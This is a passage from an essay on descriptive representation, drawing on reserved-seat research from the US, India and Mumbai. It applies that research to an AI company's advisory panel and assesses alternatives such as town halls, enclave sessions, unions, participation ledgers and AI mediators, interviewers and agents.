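The Court set no end date for such districts, but it noted that a 2023 decision had left open whether drawing districts by race could "extend indefinitely into the future" despite changed conditions. The changes it listed included a large rise in Black officeholding and the near disappearance of racial gaps in voter registration and turnout by 2004.

Kagan replied that the old test already contained "built-in sunset clauses". Plaintiffs could succeed only where a minority group still lived close together and voters still split along racial lines, so the law would stop applying as those conditions faded. The number of successful suits had fallen in every decade since 1982. In her view, only Congress had the authority to end the protection sooner.

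She also doubted that the gains in Black officeholding would last without the law that had helped to produce them. The number of Black legislators elected with the districts in place is little guide to how many would win without them, and any review of a reserved seat faces the same difficulty. High turnout shows that Black citizens can vote, but they could vote in large numbers and still lose every election. The majority did not consider whether Black constituents speak openly to white representatives, so its evidence has almost no bearing on communicative distrust.

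India set an end date for its reserved seats but allowed the legislature to extend it. The American law depended on conditions, which the Court then made much harder to meet. A date or a list of conditions offers little protection against whoever can change it.

### What happened when seats lapsed in Mumbai

The best way to find out whether a group still needs its reserved seats is to remove some of them and see what happens. Mumbai's city council elections did this by accident, because a lottery before each election reserved a third of the seats for women for that election only. According to a summary of the research on adambrown.info, the political scientist Rikhil Bhavnani looked at the seats open to everyone in 2002 and compared those that had been reserved for women in 1997 with those that had not. Because a lottery had chosen the 1997 seats, the two groups should otherwise have been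 similar.

Bhavnani's *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?* (2009) found that a woman was about five times as likely to win a seat if it had been reserved for women at the previous election. The increase was about 18 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 4 to 22 percent. Some of the women who had first won reserved seats won again, and parties seem to have learned that women could win. But men still took nearly four out of five of the formerly reserved seats.

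Later studies found much smaller effects elsewhere. *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?* (Bhavnani 2016) examined India's reserved seats for the Scheduled Castes. When officials redrew constituencies, they calculated how many reserved seats each administrative district should have, and some districts lost one largely because the number had to be rounded. *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood 2026) followed more than 25,000 village councils in two states through four elections.

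| Lapsed seats | Later change in the group's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Women, Mumbai city council | 17.9 points (95% interval 7.0 to 28.8) |
| Women, village councils in Birbhum, West Bengal | 5.7 points (−0.2 to 11.6) |
| Women, village council heads in Uttar Pradesh | 1 to 4 points |
| Women, village council heads in Rajasthan | Zero or negative |
| Scheduled Castes, state legislatures | 2.3 points (−1.4 to 6.0) |

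Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood found a likely reason in Rajasthan, where they had callers telephone about 1,000 village council heads. In seats reserved for women, only 9 percent of calls reached the elected woman, and male relatives answered 85 percent. In open seats, 76 percent reached the officeholder. Villagers can't learn that women govern well if they deal only with a husband or son, and the woman gains little experience to use in her next campaign. In the city of Jaipur, nearly 32 percent of calls to reserved seats reached the woman, which may partly explain why Mumbai did better. But Motghare (2022), in *Contemporaneous and Lasting effects of Electoral Gender Quotas*, found that villages in the state of Jharkhand continued to elect more women as council heads after the quota lapsed.

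The obstacle for the Scheduled Caste legislators was instead their parties, which were about 14 percentage points less likely to renominate them than other incumbents, even after Bhavnani adjusted for age, education, wealth and several other characteristics. He couldn't tell whether the parties were discriminating or reacting to poor performance. His results suggest India's ministers were right that the Scheduled Castes would lose seats without reserved seats, although nobody had tested the claim before Parliament renewed the reservation. The result might be different if India ended all the reserved seats at once, because parties would face more pressure to nominate Scheduled Caste candidates.

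These studies measure who wins elections, whereas Mansbridge's argument depends on what representatives contribute once in office. Still, they suggest two checks before the AI company ends the blind member's reserved seat. The company should ask whether she has actually done the job, since her colleagues would have learned nothing from a member the chair never called on. It should also ask whether it would appoint a blind person to an ordinary seat, because it both nominates and chooses the panel's members, as parties and voters do in an election.

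### A review for the blind member's seat

The company could review the seat every two years, using three measures:

| What to measure | How | Sign that the seat may no longer be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of views | Ask 200 blind users the same questions twice, a month apart and in different words | Most give the same answer both times |
| Candor | Assign users at random to a session with only blind people or to a mixed session with company staff | Both kinds of session bring up the same problems about equally often |
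| Uptake | Compare the panel's discussions with what disability organizations and parties have proposed | Clear positions exist, and sighted members raise them unprompted |

Suppose that at the first review, users are asked each question twice. 90 percent give the same answer both times about whether the model should mention scars, but only 65 percent do about whether it should guess moods. In the separate sessions, 30 percent say that the model has misread their medicine labels, compared with 12 percent in the mixed sessions. People still seem to be holding back in the mixed sessions, and their views on moods are unsettled, so the seat should stay. Unsteady answers alone would be weaker evidence for keeping it, since people also waver on old questions that are hard. The reviewers could check for this by including a familiar question, such as whether a sighted friend should mention a scar.

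Two years later, the answers about moods are as stable as those about scars, the sessions no longer differ, and two national organizations have published guidance that the ethicist on the panel often cites. The company could then suspend the reserved seat as a trial before ending it permanently. The panel would examine the model's next feature without a blind member, while a dozen blind users examined it separately. If the users found a serious problem that the panel had missed, the company would restore the seat.

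Neither the company nor the blind member should run this review. Disability organizations could choose one reviewer and the company another, and those two could agree on a third. All three would need access to the panel's records, and they should publish their reasons. The company should set aside money for the research in advance, and the seat should continue until the review is complete. Otherwise the company could end the seat by not paying for the research. Blind users could also vote on whether to keep the seat, much as Māori voters influence the number of their seats by choosing an electoral roll.

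Without such rules, the company might end the seat because the issue looks settled: complaints about face descriptions have stopped, the sighted members all agree on a policy, and nobody has proposed a change for two years. But the sighted members don't use the feature, and blind users may have stopped complaining because complaining never achieved anything, like the man who told the lawyer that the model worked fine, mostly. Only the separate sessions would reveal why they stopped, so the reviewers should never treat silence as evidence of trust.

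The opposite mistake is to keep a seat because the person who holds it controls the review. The blind member might choose which users to interview, report that they still distrust the company, and conclude that they need her for another term. She may sincerely believe this. The company might gladly agree if she rarely objected and her presence made its decisions look fair. Meanwhile, another group, such as people with speech impairments, would have no seat. Indian legislators in reserved seats have a milder conflict of interest, because they can vote on extensions but are too few to pass one alone.

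### When new questions keep arriving

AI may change so quickly that blind users' interests never stay settled for long. They might agree about photographs just as the company releases glasses that describe the world as they walk. They would then have to decide whether the glasses should mention that a stranger on the train is staring. Their views on photographs would help a little, but a warning in the moment could protect someone or merely frighten them. A year later the model might fill in forms and pay bills for them, and they would have to decide what it should read aloud before it signs. OpenAI gave a similar reason for rewriting its Model Spec.

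So the condition can return, and a fixed two-year interval may be too long. The company should also hold a review whenever it adds a feature that substantially changes what blind people use the model for. But if any new feature were enough to renew the seat, the seat would never end, and the review would become as routine as India's extensions.

One remedy is to require the reviewers to name a specific question that blind users haven't yet worked out, such as whether the glasses should report that someone is staring, and to explain why those users' experience bears on it. A general claim like "AI is changing fast" would not qualify. The seat could then last until users had tried the feature and discussed it, perhaps for a year. It would end if the reviewers could name no such question and found no remaining distrust.

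The next unsettled question may also matter most to a different group. If the company gives the model a voice that can imitate a dead relative, a widower who talks to the model at night will have more at stake than most blind users. The panel could reserve one seat, for a limited term, for whichever group a new feature affects most. Someone would still have to identify that group, and the nine other members might not know any widowers who use the model this way.

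## What else can restore communication under distrust?

An AI company could learn about widowers who talk to its model at night without giving one of them a seat on its panel. It could meet them regularly, ask a bereavement charity about them, or have an AI model interview them. To do a descriptive representative's job, any of these methods would have to get people to speak candidly, convey what they said to the panel accurately, and uncover problems nobody had thought to ask about. Someone would also have to be accountable for what the company did next.

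### Continuing contact and online town halls

A representative from outside a group can at least keep talking to it. Mansbridge's *Recursive Representation in the Representative System* describes an ideal in which representatives and constituents listen to each other, revise their views, respond, and listen again. Suppose the lawyer on the panel tells blind users that the model will stop guessing strangers' moods. One of them answers that he relies on the guesses in sales meetings. The lawyer suggests making them optional, and he says he would never find the setting with his screen reader. She would have missed this problem in an ordinary consultation, which would have ended before his second reply.

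Mansbridge accepts that this ideal may often be too demanding to achieve, though she adds that the most active and affluent political donors already enjoy such contact, even at the national level. She doesn't offer it as an alternative to descriptive representation, which she thinks makes it easier to achieve. Someone has to start the conversation, and Black constituents were more willing to do so with Black legislators. An outsider might earn the same frankness after years of effort, but the doctors in Oakland had only a few Saturdays.

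Online meetings make regular contact easier. *Politics with the People*, by Neblo, Esterling and Lazer, argues for connecting citizens and officials through deliberative town halls, which they tried out with sitting members of Congress. *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, by Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues (2015), analyzes the results. In 2006, 12 members of the House held 19 sessions on immigration with about 20 constituents in each. In 2008, Senator Carl Levin met 175 people to discuss policy on terrorism and detainees. The researchers randomly assigned willing constituents either to read background material and attend a session or only to read the material. Attendees typed questions, a screener posted them in roughly the order they arrived, and the member answered aloud for at least half an hour.

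Attending a House session raised trust in the member by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with reading alone. It raised the share who intended to vote for the member by about 14 percentage points, though the estimated 10-point rise in actual votes could easily be due to chance. People also moved toward the member's position on whether undocumented immigrants should have a path to citizenship, but their views on legal immigration, which hardly came up, did not shift significantly. *Online Town Hall Meetings* (Lazer, Neblo and colleagues, 2009) reports that 95 percent of participants wanted to attend similar events again. The sessions were also more likely than traditional venues to attract people frustrated with the political system, which is encouraging for a company that many people distrust.

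But these are all changes in the constituents. One representative said he or she had "learned a lot from the session", but the experiments did not test whether members changed their positions. Abernathy, Esterling and colleagues (2019) likewise found that telephone town halls with four members of Congress improved constituents' opinions of the member. An AI company could hold similar meetings and make blind users happier with a model that still misreads their medicine labels. The format also suits some subjects better than others. People can question a senator about immigration in front of 20 strangers, but the warehouse packer probably wouldn't tell such a group how she tricks the scheduling system.

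### Letting a group deliberate alone first

Mixed meetings can silence people even when nobody intends it. Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, cite several studies in which women, immigrants using a second language, and people with less education were less likely to speak or to influence others, even in fairly well-designed forums. They recommend letting these groups meet separately before they join a wider discussion.

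Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, studied one such meeting. In 2006 more than 40 cities in Silicon Valley were planning a wireless broadband network. Two centers at Santa Clara University brought together 12 residents from the groups least likely to have broadband at home, including people who were poor, disabled, elderly or Black. Over three weekends the residents studied the issue, questioned 11 experts at a public hearing and wrote ten pages of recommendations. Fifteen similar people who did not take part answered some of the same surveys as the participants.

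Critics of separate meetings, most notably the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, warn that like-minded people may push one another toward extremes or suppress disagreement. But in this group, many members could not name a single disagreement among themselves after the first weekend, and all 12 could by the end. Some wanted free broadband, as an outsider might have expected of poor residents, while others feared that a free service would be a worse one, or that people would not value what they hadn't paid for. The group eventually recommended a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security that full-price customers would get.

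Members' trust in other people rose by 11 points on a 100-point scale, while the comparison group's did not change, but 12 people are too few to be confident about this. Members' trust in local government stayed the same. Nobody put the same questions to a mixed group, so we can't tell from this case whether meeting separately made people more candid. The case shows that a disadvantaged group can work out a detailed position on a fairly new issue without an expert doing it for them. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that newness may help, because people can't easily fit an emerging issue into political views they already hold.

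Abdullah and colleagues would choose members for their shared position in society, since choosing people who already agree risks the extremism Sunstein describes. The position can be specific to one issue. For example, affluent American teenagers have many advantages but little power over their schools' speech rules. By the same reasoning, widowers attached to a chatbot could have their own session even if they have no history of exclusion.

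Someone must then explain the group's conclusions to the people who decide. In Silicon Valley, the organizers held a videoconference with 60 representatives of cities, community groups and broadband companies. The AI company could also send the panel a written report, but an engineer could not ask a report why blind users wanted optional mood guesses.

### Unions, community groups and lasting publics

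The packer may already have a union steward to tell, who hears about unfair shifts every week and can pass on a complaint without naming her. If the employer ignores it, the union can apply pressure, and its members may be able to vote for a strike. In many unions members can also vote the steward out, which blind users can't do to the blind member of the panel. An intermediary like this could pass all four tests where people trust it. But unions have declined in several countries, as Mansbridge notes, and chatbot users have no equivalent.

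Henry Farrell, who criticized advisory panels as unaccountable, and the political scientist Hahrie Han argue more broadly that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to short-lived panels and too little to lasting, organized publics such as parties, unions and social movements. In their account, people work out what they want by acting with others on a common problem, so they don't come to politics with fully formed interests that a panel can collect. People also accept defeats and compromises because they expect to deal with the same people again, an expectation that members of a panel dissolving in a month don't have. Farrell and Han agree that citizens' juries can play a useful supporting role.

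Their main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes 46 Islamic centers and community organizations, rural white residents, Black barbershops, churches and about 500 childcare centers. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade* outraged the coalition's progressive Christians, while many of its Muslim and rural members supported it. The groups' leaders had been negotiating with one another for years, so they had more reason to keep working together than a panel of strangers would have had, and the coalition held. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation.

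This is a strong argument about power, which the packer lacks if the company refuses to put her complaint on the agenda. It is less helpful when a decision can't wait. In Farrell and Han's other example, the American system for allocating kidneys, doctors, patients and donor families took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The company's model would have changed many times by then. Lasting organizations can also do harm, as Farrell and Han concede when they mention the civic associations that helped the Nazis rise in Germany. An organization's officials may also lose touch with its members, just as a panelist can. A disability organization staffed mostly by sighted professionals might have a firm position on privacy but not know that the model misreads medicine labels.

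### A record of what became of each complaint

A company can make it easier to check whether it keeps its promise to listen. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger", a machine-readable record that links each contribution from the public to any changes it led to. Suppose a blind man reports that the model read "take one tablet" as "take ten". The ledger would record his report, the terms on which he agreed to share it, the change the engineers made, and a test showing the model's answers before and after the change. The company would run the test again on every later version to catch the mistake if it returned.

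Mushkani adds two incentives. "Capability Vouchers" would let authorized community representatives restrict or pause a feature, such as reading medicine labels, within an organization that had agreed to this. "Participation Credits" would pay contributors when their tests remained useful. The proposal draws on four urban planning projects that used AI. In one of them, people in Montreal helped produce 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations for images of public spaces. The four projects' accounts of participation were mostly narratives, so it was hard to trace a particular contribution to a particular change. Mushkani has checked that the record format works but has not yet tested the ledger in a live system.

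Of the options here, the ledger best settles who answers for the result, provided the company can't withdraw from it whenever a voucher becomes inconvenient. It helps much less with the other tests. A detailed record could even make the packer less candid, because she may not want her trick stored in any database, however careful the privacy terms. And the ledger can be used to follow up only on what somebody has already reported.

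### AI mediators

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, an AI system for finding common ground in a group. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that one language model drafts statements from the participants' written opinions, and another predicts how much they will support each draft. Participants then criticize the result and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups ended up less divided. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised drafts gave minority opinions somewhat more weight.

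Ordinary AI summaries seem to do worse. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that they tend to drop uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were. In Weinberg's hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighborhood, and a summary might fold them into "community impact" without anyone noticing. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system categorized their comments and letting them flag mistakes.

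A mediator could therefore help the panel hear a large group accurately, but it starts from what people choose to write. If a hundred blind users all wrote about mood guesses, the system could draft an excellent statement on that topic, but it would not mention the misread labels.

### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer can at least ask follow-up questions. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or an AI. The students described a time they got help with their studies and a time they needed help but didn't ask for it. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and students wrote about 65 percent more in reply, but only students talking to the AI skipped questions. Coders found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, though the sample was too small to rule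 out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

Some people seem franker with an AI. In *MimiTalk* (2025), participants spoke more openly to an AI about sensitive subjects such as academic integrity, but human interviewers heard richer accounts of specific bad experiences. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects like crime and personal finances with an AI as with a person. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off similar to *MimiTalk*'s among 15 students, who felt less social pressure with the AI but tended to elaborate less. The AI asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9 percent of its turns. It used a model from mid-2025, so a current one might do better.

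These results suggest that an AI interviewer would help the widower more than the packer. He may be less embarrassed talking to a machine than to the lawyer, but if the machine belongs to the company, the packer's employer is no less likely to find out.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

*HABERMOLT*, a public website, goes further by letting AI agents take part in people's place. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join debates without asking the user again (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements other agents propose. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents.

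Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and similar users may have chosen similar debates, but the pattern suggests that the models' own tendencies were displacing the users' views.

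Users could correct their agents at any time, but of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site, only eight had ever revised an opinion. Corrections also did not change what an agent had contributed to earlier debates. Representation by agents therefore depends on a check that people seldom make, much as Swain's interviewee said Black voters seldom checked on their own representatives.

An agent faces a harder problem when its user has no view to report. A blind member can ask herself how she would react, but a model has only its notes and whatever its training inclines it to produce. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case by asking models either to predict how each of 100 invented American voters would vote or to judge which vote would serve that voter's interests. On contested issues, Claude Sonnet's predictions matched its own default position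 57 percent of the time, while its judgments of voters' long-term interests matched it 72 percent of the time. Averaged across four models, support for more immigration was 59 percent when they predicted votes and 92 percent when they judged long-term interests. The shift toward the models' defaults was largest for Republican and low-income voters.

The same method moved votes closer to expert opinion on questions such as vaccination, where experts largely agree. But experts have no consensus on whether glasses should report that a stranger is staring. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether they would have come to agree with the model. Even so, the result counts against the hope that an agent could stand in for people on unformed interests. The voters it served worst also resemble the people an AI company's panel is most likely to lack.

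### Would people accept a go-between from the company they distrust?

Developers have begun to build such tools. Zhang and colleagues mention Anthropic Interviewer, which the company has used to interview large numbers of people in several languages. Their own participants' trust in an AI interviewer depended less on how well it talked than on what was at stake and what using it suggested about the organizer. Several brought up job interviews unprompted, apparently because they expected to meet an AI interviewer there. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by an AI, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. So the people whose distrust the company most needs to overcome are probably the least likely to use its go-between, and the transcripts would overrepresent everyone else.

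Someone else could run the tool. Guven and colleagues used a small model with openly available weights on their own computers, so no transcript went to an AI developer. A union could interview packers the same way, remove anything that identified a warehouse, and give the panel the rest. To find out how much this matters, the company could pay for an experiment in which the same AI interviews all the packers, but the union runs it for half of them and the company runs it for the other half. If many more packers admitted to tricking the scheduling system when the union was in charge, the company would know that packers were holding back because of who ran the AI, and that a better interviewer would not solve the problem.

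### What could replace a reserved seat

| Method | Do people speak candidly? | Does the panel hear it accurately? | Can unforeseen issues come up? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online town hall | On public matters | Yes, directly | Mostly within the set topic | The representative, on the spot |
| Separate group session | Probably | If someone who was there explains it | Yes | Nobody, unless the company must reply |
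| Union or community group | Where members trust it | Through its officials | When members report problems | Its leaders, to its members |
| Participation ledger | Little help, and may deter some | Yes, and others can check | No | The company, if the rules bind it |
| AI mediator | Untested on private matters | Fairly well | Only if a participant writes about them | Whoever runs it |
| AI interviewer | About embarrassing things, less so about risky ones | Depends on the summary | Sometimes | Whoever runs it |
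| AI agent | Depends on the interview | Poorly | Poorly | In theory the user, who rarely checks |

A trusted organization is the best replacement for a descriptive member when the people it represents already know what they want. The union could argue for explanations of shift assignments at least as well as a former packer on the panel, and with more force. Town halls, ledgers, AI mediators and AI interviewers work better alongside a descriptive member than in place of one. A blind member could use interviews to check whether other people share her dislike of mood guesses, and a ledger to show them what she has achieved.

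For issues that nobody has yet put into words, only separate sessions with blind users come close to replacing a blind panel member. If a dozen blind users met whenever the company planned a new feature, and could question the panel in person, a reserved seat might add little. But those users would themselves be descriptive representatives, meeting outside the panel instead of sitting on it. The company would also have to know when to call them. Suppose an engineer mentions in passing that the new glasses will switch off their camera in hospitals to protect other patients' privacy. A sighted panel might see no reason to consult anyone, but a blind member would point out that she needs the camera to find the exit.
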